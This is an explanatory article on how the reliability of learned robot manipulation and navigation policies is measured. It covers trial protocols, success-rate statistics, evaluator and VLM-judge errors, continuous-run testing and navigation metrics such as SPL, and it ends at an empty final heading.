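# Measuring the reliability of learned robot policies: success rates, kinds of failure and the cost of rare failures

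## What does it mean for a learned robot policy to be reliable?

A learned robot policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements, using rules learned from training data instead of written by a programmer. Engineers train such policies mainly for manipulation, where an arm and gripper handle objects, and for navigation, where a robot moves from one place to another. A policy is reliable, roughly speaking, if people can count on it to do its job. This definition covers several properties, and a policy can have one without the others.

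Most factory robots have no learned policy. An engineer programs a motion once and the arm repeats it, while fixtures hold every part in the same spot so that the motion still fits. The engineer can check the motion before the line starts, and later faults come mostly from wear, a bad sensor or a part that arrives crooked. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a shift from this repetitive automation towards homes, offices and shops, where objects aren't held in fixed positions. A learned policy computes a new motion from each new set of camera images, so an engineer can't check the motion in advance.

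### What a policy is and how engineers train one

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of the actions $A_t$ given the observation $o_t$ at time $t$. The observation holds camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The actions usually form a "chunk", a short sequence of future commands. Physical Intelligence's policy π0 predicts 50 commands at a time and carries out 16 or 25 of them before computing the next chunk (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). The arm therefore acts on an old observation for half a second or more. Many policies also draw their actions from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same scene can go differently.

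Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, engineers take a large model that already links images and text, mostly from the web, and train it further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, count a model as a VLA only if it generates control commands itself, which excludes models that just select from a set of pre-built skills.

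Most training is imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the commands. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible. In the notation of *RL²-VLA* (2026), it maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell_t)]$, the average log-probability of the demonstrated chunk of commands given the observation $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell_t$. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries the task itself, a reward $r_t$ scores what happens, and training increases the expected total $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r_t]$, where the factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

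A VLA usually needs fine-tuning, a further round of training, before it is useful on a particular robot. By default this training uses demonstrations of the task, but engineers can add reinforcement learning. Kadam and Parsa describe a method called RECAP, which combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from experts. It roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of the tasks its developers tried.

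### Why inspection is not enough

A learned policy does not contain rules that a person could read. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, with no separate rule for scissors or dropped towels. For simpler controllers, engineers can sometimes prove that the robot will never enter a forbidden region. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) explains that such proofs are impractical for learned policies because the methods typically need a model of the environment and strictly limit how complex the policy may be. Engineers therefore have to treat the policy as a black box, running it and counting its successes and failures.

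A policy's training score is a poor substitute for counting how often it succeeds. Imitation learning trains a policy to match recorded commands closely, but a small error can put the arm in a position that no demonstrator visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. Gao and colleagues cite a study of six saved policy versions in which the match to demonstrated commands correlated only weakly with success on a real robot (an average of 0.308, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Intuition is not much help in predicting failures either. Agia lists changes that disrupt current vision-language-action models (VLAs), including changes in an object's pose, the lighting and the phrasing of the instruction, and warns that designers may be unable to anticipate some of the resulting failures.

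### One trial, from set-up to verdict

A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one attempt by a robot at a task from a set starting arrangement. For example, *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an arm with a two-finger gripper moves items from one tote, an open plastic bin, to another. One camera is on the arm's wrist, and a second gives an over-the-shoulder view. Arkhangelskiy fine-tuned four policies on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation.

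The operator puts, say, eight batteries in the source tote, enters the count and presses start. Where the batteries lie, where the totes and the outer camera stand and how the light falls make up the trial's initial conditions. A scheduler has picked one of the policies at random, and the operator does not know which. The arm now has 30 seconds per item, four minutes in all. (A person working by hand needs about 2.7 seconds per item.)

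During the run, the only thing the operator may do is trigger a safety stop. The launch post for PhAIL mentions an arm that tried to put one tote inside the other, and arms that pushed totes off the table. A safety stop is one kind of intervention, meaning any human action that a robot needs to continue. Resets and rescues are other kinds. When the run ends, the operator counts the items in each tote and the items lost outside both, and records one of three outcomes: success, safety stop or out of time.

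A policy's success rate is the share of trials that meet the success criterion, which the testers should write down beforehand. Suppose a robot has to move eight batteries out of a tote. Six reach their destination, one ends up on the floor and one is still in the tote. If the task was to move all eight, this is one failed trial and the success rate is 0%. If each battery counts as a trial, six out of eight succeeded and the rate is 75%.

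Of the two missing batteries, only the one on the floor is a hard failure, meaning one from which the policy cannot recover by itself. Arkhangelskiy counts as hard failures any item lost outside the workspace, any dropped item still lying there at the end, and the operation that set off a safety stop. The battery left in the tote is only late, since the policy was still working when time ran out. The distinction matters a good deal in these data because running out of time was the most common reason episodes did not succeed for all four policies, at 64% to 89% of episodes, while the arms dropped 3.5% to 5.7% of items outside the workspace.

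Other teams count failures and interventions differently. *Habilis-β* (2026), in which a humanoid packs boxes on a moving conveyor, counts a timeout as an intervention. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) counts any operation that needs a human as a failure in one of its sorting tasks. In each trial in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), the robot empties a bin of 30 transparent bags, with one minute for each bag, and one common failure is that the gripper takes several bags at once. Gao and colleagues point out that a 90% success rate with retries is not the same result as 90% at the first attempt.

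### A trial as a coin toss

The simplest mathematical model of a trial is the toss of a biased coin. Vincent and colleagues treat each result as a variable $X$ that equals 1 for a success, with probability $p$, and 0 for a failure. The failure rate per trial is then $1-p$, though engineers also quote failures per hour or per kilometre. After $n$ trials with $k$ successes, the observed success rate $k/n$ is an estimate of the true rate $p$, which no one can observe directly.

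A policy's measured success rate can differ greatly from its true rate. If a policy with a true success rate of $p = 90\%$ is run $n = 20$ times, it will succeed in all 20 trials about 12% of the time and in 16 or fewer about 13% of the time. One laboratory could honestly report 100% and another 80% for the same policy on the same task. The typical error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or nearly 7 percentage points here, and halving it takes four times as many trials. Careful papers therefore report a confidence bound, which is a limit on $p$ computed by a method that is wrong in at most a stated share of cases.

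This arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, meaning that no outcome influences another, and the probability of success stays the same throughout. Vincent and colleagues point out that a team can easily violate these assumptions by testing until the results look good, or by testing through the afternoon as the setting sun changes the light. They advise fixing the number of trials, and the rule for choosing initial conditions, before the first run.

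In bin picking, conditions change as the robot empties the bin. *Pickalo* (2026) ran a bin-picking system for 30 minutes at a time on a bin of about 350 objects. Performance fell in the last ten minutes because the remaining objects tended to lie near the walls, where the gripper fitted badly. *Habilis-β* refills its bins once they are less than 10% full and the robot has failed three times in a row. This keeps the task from getting ever harder, but it also makes the conditions of the next pick depend on earlier failures.

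Items within one run also share a starting arrangement, so their results tend to be correlated. An episode in Arkhangelskiy's data has about 4.4 placements. These carry about as much information as two independent placements, according to the correction Arkhangelskiy fitted for one of the benchmark's statistical tests.

A policy has a true success rate only relative to its operating distribution, which is the range of situations it will meet in use and how often each occurs. If situation $s$ occurs with frequency $w_s$ and the policy succeeds there with probability $p_s$, the overall rate is $p = \sum_s w_s p_s$. Changing the frequencies can therefore change $p$ even if the policy stays the same.

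Arkhangelskiy's results show how much a policy's average can depend on the mix of layouts. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 completed 57.8% of its work when the outer camera was on the same side as the target tote, and 35.6% when it was on the opposite side, where the source tote partly blocked the camera's view. An even mix of the two layouts gives an average of 46.7%, but a warehouse that used the opposite-side layout nine times in ten would get about 38%.

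A single $p$ also doesn't show which tasks a policy fails at. On an even mix of spoons and scissors, a policy that always moves spoons and never manages scissors has a success rate of 50%, and so does one that succeeds half the time with either. The difference matters because the owner of the first policy can prevent its failures by keeping scissors away from it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a consistency score to distinguish such cases among software agents. They run each task $t$ several times, compute its success rate $\hat{p}_t$, and average $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ over the tasks. The first policy would score 1, and the second would score about 0 with many runs of each task.

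### Four things "reliable" can mean

People who call a robot reliable may mean that it usually succeeds, that it runs for a long time without help, that it never does anything terrible, or that it keeps working somewhere new. A robot can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, as a hypothetical example shows. A warehouse tests four arms, each of which handles 1,000 jars in a ten-hour day. Each jar is one trial, which succeeds if the jar is in the target tote within 30 seconds.

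| Arm | Success rate | Interventions per day | Worst failure | Success rate at a second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0 | A jar arrives late | 94% |
| B | 99.5% | 5 | The gripper jams | 99% |
| C | 99.9% | 1 | About once in 100 days, a full tote lands in a walkway | 99.8% |
| D | 99.9% | 1 | A jar breaks | 60% |

Arm A misses the time limit 50 times a day but never needs a person to intervene. Arm B fails a tenth as often, but every failure jams the gripper, so it runs for two hours on average before somebody has to go to it. Arms C and D have the same success and intervention rates, but C will eventually drop a tote where people walk, and D performs badly when the company moves it to a building with different lighting. A buyer who saw only the success rates would rank A last and could not tell C from D.

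The usual measure of how long a robot runs without help is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is operating time divided by the number of failures, sometimes including interventions. The result depends on what counts as a failure. The PhAIL launch post reports 4.0 minutes between failures or assists for the best of its four policies. Arkhangelskiy's formula for this measure counts any item that misses the time limit, and many of the counted failures were due to slowness. The operator pressed the safety stop on that policy in only 4% to 5% of episodes.

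Severity is how much harm or loss a failure causes, regardless of how often it happens. Rabanser and colleagues define risk in the classical way, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They deliberately leave risk out of their overall reliability score, because a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would look fine in an average.

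A good test result is least safe to rely on when a policy is used in a new setting. Gao and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned VLA, succeeded in 95.3% of trials on a standard simulated benchmark using a single external camera. When testers changed the camera's viewpoint, the rate fell to 16.8%. According to the research group Epoch AI, most robot demonstrations show machines fine-tuned for specific tasks in specific settings. The group advises assuming no transfer to other settings unless someone has explicitly shown it.

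## How is a success rate measured on a physical robot arm?

A physical robot never starts from exactly the same state twice, whereas a simulator can restore every object exactly. Between physical trials, objects shift by a few millimetres and the light changes. Somebody also has to decide whether a crooked shirt counts as folded. Testers therefore need a protocol, meaning rules for setting up, running and scoring each trial, so that the result depends on the policy and not on who tested it or when.

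In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues set out such a protocol for learned policies. They wrote it because papers commonly reported little more than a success percentage, leaving out the number of runs, the initial conditions and often the definition of success. Their examples come from tests on Franka arms, a common research model, at Toyota Research Institute.

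### Agreeing on what counts as success

Three of Kress-Gazit and colleagues watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate above the table, put the cup down and tip it over. Two of them called the run a failure and the third called it a success. The criterion "the robot poured the ice into the sink" doesn't settle whether tipping the cup over counts as a failure. A better criterion requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour out all the cubes and put the cup back without tipping it over. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want the person who designed the behaviour to write the criterion and somebody else to apply it, since a reader who doesn't already know what the writer meant can more easily notice a gap in the wording.

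Success rates are comparable only if they use the same success criterion, however precise each criterion is. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a success criterion, and no two stated the same one. For a grasp, one paper required the hand to hold the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation.

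### Matching the starting arrangement

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from the same five starting arrangements, with five runs from each. Policy A succeeded in 72% of its runs and policy B in 80%. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements. From the other two, A succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and B in 5 of 10. The arrangement therefore mattered far more than the policy. A tester who happened to start A mostly from the hard arrangements and B mostly from the easy ones would have reported a large difference between the policies, though these runs give little evidence of one.

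To prevent this, the tester starts every policy from the same set of arrangements. Software can help by overlaying a saved photograph of each arrangement on the live camera image, so the tester can move the objects until the two line up. Marks on the table are a cruder alternative.

Matched arrangements can also reveal unintended changes in the test conditions. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team ran policy A eight more times, twice from each of four old arrangements, and it failed every time. Before the move, it had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from those four arrangements, including every run from two of them. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight straight failures would have been about 1 in 4,400. Something that changed in the room affected the policy, though the test can't show what it was. The effect resembles the 22-point gap between the camera and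 tote layouts in PhAIL. A team that had tested policy A before the move and a rival after it could have mistaken the effect of the move for a difference between the policies.

Twenty-five runs from five arrangements give a good estimate of the success rate on those five, but a poor estimate across the range of arrangements the robot will meet in use, because a sixth might be as hard as the worst two. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore ask testers to show the arrangements they used and to say whether these resemble the training data or were chosen to differ from it.

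### Blind runs in one session

Conditions in a room change over time, so the protocol calls for interleaving trials of all the policies in one session, instead of testing one policy on Monday and the next on Thursday. A change in the light then affects every policy about equally.

The evaluator should also not know which policy is running. Many runs end in a doubtful state, such as an object half on its target, and an evaluator who hopes the new method wins may score these generously without noticing. Even with blinding, people who have recorded demonstrations know how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore keep the demonstrators out of the evaluation and have the same person or group score every policy.

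### Counts and subgoals

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In a pancake task, two arms each pick up a spatula, one flips the pancake, and the other lifts it onto a plate. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that every true success rate was equally likely before the runs, Kress-Gazit and colleagues calculated an 11% probability that B is the better policy. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that probability would be almost zero.

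They also recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about subgoals and mishaps that the evaluator answers during each run. The pancake rubric gave these results:

| Question | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the whole task succeed? | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |
| Did both arms pick up their spatulas? | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Did the robot flip the pancake? | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
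| Did the robot pick the pancake up? | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Did the robot collide with anything? | 0 of 18 | 2 of 17 | 0 of 23 |

Policy C had a success rate of only 17%, even though it flipped the pancake in every trial. Of its 19 failures, 18 happened when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards, so its developers know to look at that step.

Policies with nearly equal success rates can differ just as much. In another test, a two-armed robot had to put an energy bar on a wooden tray. Two policies each ran twice from each of ten starting arrangements, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. Policy A succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and policy B in 14 of 20, so their success rates give no reason to prefer either. But six of A's seven failures were bad grasps, in which the gripper missed the bar or dropped it early. B picked the bar up in all 20 runs, and in its six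 failures it then moved away from the tray or left the bar somewhere else. A user might well prefer one kind of failure to the other.

Software can answer some of the questions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote rules as formulas over sensor readings, for example that the gripper must stay above a certain height whenever it touches the bowl. A program then checked every recording and measured by what margin the robot kept or broke each rule. They also measured how smooth the motion was. Two successful runs of a bowl-pushing policy took 4 and 15 seconds, and in the longer one the arm waved back and forth above the bowl.

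### Toyota's 1,800 blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) is the largest published test along these lines. It comes from the same institute, and the team included all eight people who wrote the 2024 protocol. A large behavior model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then tested whether it did better at a given task than a policy trained from scratch on that task alone.

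The study included 1,800 blind trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 trials in simulation. The hardware trials covered eight tasks, from moving a kiwi to the middle of a table to coring and slicing an apple, with 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and test condition. An evaluator used an image overlay to set up one arrangement of the scene, then ran every policy from it once in random order, restoring the scene each time. The evaluator then moved on to the next arrangement.

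After fine-tuning on each task, the broadly trained policies beat the single-task ones when the team pooled results over tasks. They also needed three to five times less task-specific data to reach the same performance. On one task, setting a breakfast table, the single-task policy never succeeded, and a broadly trained policy did better with 15% of the task's demonstrations. In simulation, the advantage of broad training was statistically clear on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under unfamiliar conditions, where the team changed lighting, textures and camera positions. Without fine-tuning, the broadly trained policy was no better than the single-task ones.

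The rubric was useful on the five hardest real tasks. Both kinds of policy failed so often that success rates distinguished them on only two of the tasks, while the share of subgoals completed distinguished them on four.

The Toyota team also measured how often its evaluators were wrong, which few teams do. Other staff rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of cases and with the answers to individual rubric questions in 6.25%. An error rate of about 2% is harmless when policies succeed about half the time, as the team intended. But it would make the measurement useless for a policy that fails once in 1,000 trials, because there would be around 23 wrong verdicts for each real failure.

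The absolute success rates in the study mean little by themselves, as the team acknowledge. They chose the difficulty so that differences would show, and could have raised or lowered every rate by choosing other arrangements. The time limit also affects the rate. Policies for turning a mug upright did better on the real robot than in simulation, contrary to the team's expectation. The evaluator decided when to end a run on the real robot, whereas the simulator ended it at a fixed time. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate fell to a similarly low level.

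A further limitation affects nearly all robot testing. Training is partly random, so the same data and the same method can produce a better or worse policy on another attempt. If $w$ stands for the trained parameters, the success rate of a training method is

$$p(\text{success} \mid \text{data}) = \int p(\text{success} \mid w)\, p(w \mid \text{data})\, dw,$$

an average over all the policies that the training might have produced. The team's statistics cover the first factor, the performance of the particular policy they tested, and leave out the second, because training and testing many copies would have cost too much. They also found an error in how they had scaled some training data only after they had finished the trials, and repeating the trials was too expensive.

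Many of the effects they found showed up only with more trials than usual, so they warn that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

### How widely the practice has spread

The clearest adopters of the 2024 protocol are at Toyota. The acknowledgements of a follow-up project, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training Large Behavior Models for Robot Manipulation* (2026), thank one group of people for running evaluations and another for checking their quality. Adoption elsewhere is partial. *Memory Without Curation* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2026), led from Amazon's robotics laboratory, copied Toyota's way of plotting a success rate as a whole distribution instead of a single bar. PhAIL's trials are also blind, but blind testing is an old idea and may not have come from the protocol. Many papers still don't follow the most basic recommendation,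 which is to report the number of trials behind a success rate. Abuelsamen's survey found that number in only 70 of 113 papers, although Abuelsamen cautions that the count may have missed some.

### Sharing the work between laboratories

A single laboratory has a limited range of rooms, objects and people. In *RoboArena* (2025), Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues matched conditions only within each pair of runs, rather than across the whole test. A central server sends an evaluator two policies, identified only by network addresses. The evaluator chooses any scene and instruction, and runs both policies from closely matched starting conditions, restoring the scene between runs. They then give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which was better and explain why.

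To turn these preferences into a ranking, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that $A$ beats $B$ at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

A policy whose strength is 1 higher than another's wins 73% of their comparisons. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the recorded preferences. Evaluators choose their own tasks, and two policies look alike on a task that is trivial or impossible for both. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of the task and for how well each policy suits it.

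Evaluators at seven institutions made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. As a check, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in all, and ranked the seven policies by average progress. The pairwise ranking agreed with this reference ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The check somewhat favored the pairwise method, because the reference ranking used the same tasks as the pairs. Still, a policy meant for general use should be tested on tasks that its developers didn't choose, and a fixed list can't supply many of them.

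The strengths RoboArena assigns to policies do not show how often they succeed. The same strengths could describe policies that succeed 30% and 40% of the time or policies that succeed 99% and 99.5% of the time. Testers also cannot easily isolate the effect of moving the camera, because everything else changes from one comparison to the next. Atreya and colleagues did not test what happens if an evaluator deliberately submits false preferences. *RoboColosseum* (2026) extends the approach beyond RoboArena's single type of robot and can direct costly trials towards pairs of policies whose order is still uncertain.

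The alternative is to run all the policies on one set of robots. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service that tests outside teams' policies on robots it hosts. Central hosting makes conditions easier to repeat but reduces the range of tasks and rooms. Even a large central test may include few trials per task. *RoboDojo* (2026) gives each policy 180 real trials under a standard reset procedure, but these cover 18 tasks, so each task gets only ten. If the true success rate on a task is 50%, the typical error in the measured rate is then 16 percentage points. RoboDojo also includes a human benchmark, in which operators with over 1,500 hours of practice do the same tasks by remote control. This helps to separate the policy's failures from the limits of the hardware.

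*AutoEval*, a 2025 system by Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, removes most of the human labour. A trained classifier decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the robot resets the scene itself, so tests can run day and night. This limits testing to scenes that a robot can reset and makes the result depend on the classifier. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that *AutoEval* compared the complete system with human evaluation but did not measure the classifier's accuracy separately.

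### Can a vision-language model judge success?

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, could replace the human evaluator. Given a recording and the instruction, it can classify whether the robot did the task. Some developers already use these classifications to rank policies or to reward them during training.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested how reliably 13 models could judge whether a recorded robot attempt had succeeded. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas earlier test sets mostly contain failures that were staged or edited in. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that it identifies correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

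The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. The test included none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they started from. One of them had a published accuracy of 80.6%, on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. Given 30 failures and 30 successes, it labelled 58 of the 60 attempts as failures.

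The models judged outcomes well when success was visible from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way into its hole. On a set of assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60. In one recording, the gripper's jaws never closed on some grapes. The grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model labelled the attempt a success. The researchers read one model's written reasoning and found that it tended to label doubtful cases as successes.

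Such a bias distorts a success rate in a predictable way. If a judge recognises a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, a policy with true rate $p$ will appear to have the rate

$$p_{\text{judged}} = a\,p + (1-b)(1-p).$$

Suppose $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.59$, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time then appears to succeed 68% of the time, while one that succeeds 90% of the time still appears to succeed about 90% of the time. The measured gap between them is about 22 percentage points instead of 40. A tester who knows $a$ and $b$ can correct for this, but both vary a great deal between tasks, so they have to be estimated from a sample of human verdicts on the task being tested.

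Simple remedies helped only a little. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78. For now, a model can sort thousands of recordings or flag doubtful ones for a person to review, but its verdicts can't support a claim of high reliability unless people check them.

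### Running for an hour without resets

All the tests so far reset the scene before each trial, but a robot at work has to start each task from the state the last one left. Tommoro Robotics, which developed *Habilis-β*, reports that in its early experiments, policies with high single-trial success rates deteriorated quickly when they had to repeat a task. In its continuous-run protocol, the robot therefore works for an hour, and staff intervene only when a cycle times out or the operator has to abort it. The two main results are tasks completed per hour and mean time between interventions.

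On the conveyor-packing task, Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour and ran for an average of 137 seconds between interventions. Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5, which Tommoro fine-tuned in the standard way, completed 19 and averaged 46 seconds. Much of that gap came from the training data. Tommoro had recorded people repeating the task without resets and handling objects freely. When π0.5 trained on those recordings too, it completed 79 tasks and averaged 95 seconds.

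The protocol also shows a trade-off that a success rate alone doesn't show. In simulation, Tommoro trained Habilis-β both on demonstrations at their original speed and on demonstrations sped up in the phases that need little precision. The sped-up demonstrations raised output from 251 to 573 tasks per hour and the success rate from 76.8% to 78.5%, but the time between interventions fell from 72 to 39 seconds. A faster robot makes more attempts per hour, so it has more chances to fail. Whether the extra output is worth the more frequent interventions depends on how much each intervention costs.

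Some of the rules favour the robot. For example, after five interventions in a row, staff shuffle the objects in the bins, which breaks up a difficult pile. The test is also short, at one hour. A mean of 137 seconds between interventions corresponds to 26 interventions, and if these occur independently at a steady rate, the long-run average could plausibly lie between about 95 and 210 seconds. A fault that occurs once a week would almost certainly not appear in the test.

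## How is reliability measured for robots that navigate?

A robot that drives or walks can fail anywhere along its route, so a longer route gives it more chances to hit something or get lost. But researchers score most navigation benchmarks per episode, meaning one trip from a start to a goal. For robots in daily use, the number of failures per kilometre or per hour is more useful.

The choice of unit can greatly change how reliable a robot appears. Suppose a robot completes 90% of its 25-metre test trips, and failures are equally likely at every point. A 500-metre food delivery is as long as 20 of these trips, so the robot would complete only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, of its deliveries. In general, a robot that fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre has a probability of $e^{-\lambda d}$ of covering $d$ kilometres without a failure. The robot in this example fails about 4.2 times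 per kilometre. If it drove at half the speed and still failed 4.2 times per kilometre, its failures per hour would halve, but it would be no more likely to complete a delivery.

### Success weighted by path length

By 2018, navigation researchers were using so many incompatible tests that a working group met to agree on common rules. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that the robot signal when it has finished, since otherwise it could get credit for passing the goal without recognising it. The tester then measures the remaining distance along the shortest passable route, because a wall may separate the robot from a goal that is close in a straight line. By default, the trip succeeds if this distance is less than twice the robot's width.

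Their main measure is success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed trip scores 0, and a successful one scores

$$\frac{L}{\max(D, L)},$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest route and $D$ is the distance the robot actually travelled. SPL is the average score over all the trips. Three hypothetical trips show how it works:

| Shortest route | Distance travelled | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
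| 10 m | 10 m | The robot scrapes a chair and reaches the goal | 1 |
| 10 m | 20 m | It takes a detour, touches nothing and reaches the goal | 0.5 |
| 10 m | 12 m | It stops in the wrong room | 0 |

The success rate is 67% and the SPL is $(1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5$. Anderson and colleagues considered an SPL of 0.5 a good result in complex, unfamiliar surroundings. But the trip with the collision gets the highest score, because the formula has no term for collisions. The working group listed contact with obstacles only as an optional measure.

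Real robots can also score higher despite colliding more often. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) had several systems look for the same bed, 7.2 metres away. One system collided ten times in less than 8 metres and scored 0.95. Another collided twice but scored lower, at 0.92, because its path was slightly longer.

*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL may encourage collisions, since it rewards tight turns around obstacles. SPL also ignores pauses, so stopping for a minute in a doorway doesn't lower a robot's score. The penalty for a detour also depends on the length of the route. One extra metre lowers the score to 0.67 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre route. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) therefore warns against comparing SPL between datasets whose routes differ much in length.

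### Collisions, interventions and people

Reporting collisions separately would help, but teams treat them very differently. Gervet and colleagues let a robot collide up to 20 times before they counted the trip as a failure. Their best system succeeded in 54 of 60 trips, but only 6 of those 54 were free of collisions. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, end a trip at the first collision. If both teams detect contact in the same way, that rule would have reduced the success rate of Gervet and colleagues' system from 90% to 10%.

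On long outdoor routes, testers often let the robot continue after a failure and count interventions instead. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) gives an unusually clear rule for when a person steps in. The operator takes over if the vehicle is about to enter dangerous terrain or has committed to a route that would require doubling back to reach the goal. The operator then drives it to a point just past the wrong decision. A harmless wrong turn therefore counts as much as a near-crash, and the robot never has to recover from a mistake by itself.

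*Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports 4 interventions on a 400-metre pavement route for a new policy, compared with 19 and 11 for two versions of an older one. If each count comes from a single run, the new policy averaged about 10 interventions per kilometre. The rate also depends on the operator, because a nervous one intervenes early. This raises the number of interventions and lowers the number of collisions, so each figure is hard to interpret without the other.

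The pavement tests also had a pedestrian walk across the robot's path twice on each route. The new policy reached 90% of its goals but avoided the pedestrian only 76% of the time. Even a robot that never touches anyone can be a nuisance, for example by cutting between two people who are talking. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) lists eight principles for behaviour around people, including comfort, politeness and legibility (whether people can tell what the robot is about to do). Researchers can calculate some measures from recorded movements, such as how close the robot came to a passer-by, but they generally have to ask people whether they felt comfortable.

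### From simulation to six real homes

Most early research on learned navigation relied on simulators. Gervet and colleagues tested how well the results carried over by sending a small wheeled robot into six homes it had never seen. It had to find an object such as a couch or a toilet and stop within a metre of it. They compared three approaches:

- The classical system builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area until it sees the object.
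- The modular system builds the same map, but a trained component chooses where to search, based on how homes are usually laid out.
- The end-to-end system uses a single neural network to turn camera images into movements.

| System | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

Each system made 60 real trips, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 96% for the modular system's success rate. Its apparent improvement over simulation could therefore be due to chance, but the end-to-end system's large drop is too big for chance to explain.

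The table's 77% and 23% come from different versions of the end-to-end system, so they don't show how much any one version's success rate fell. Gervet and colleagues first tried four versions in one home, with ten trips each. The version that scored 77% on the simulated benchmark succeeded in 8 of 10 trips in a digital copy of the home and in none of the 10 real ones. The version that did best in the real home, with 3 successes, had scored only 48% on the benchmark. They then tested that version in all six homes, where its success rate was 23%.

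The researchers blame the difference between simulated and real images. The modular and classical systems first convert camera images into a map of objects and obstacles, using an image-recognition model trained on real photographs, and these maps look much the same in simulation and reality. The end-to-end network works directly from the images. The accuracy score of a recognition model trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 to 0.10 when the team tested it on real ones.

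Even the modular system failed for different reasons in the two settings. Five of its six real failures came from the depth sensor, which gave wrong readings from mirrors and television screens or made an open doorway look blocked. The simulated depth sensor was perfect. More than half of the simulated failures came from unrecognisable objects, which caused none of the real ones, so a developer who used the simulator to decide what to fix would have worked on the wrong problem.

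### Real-robot results in 2026

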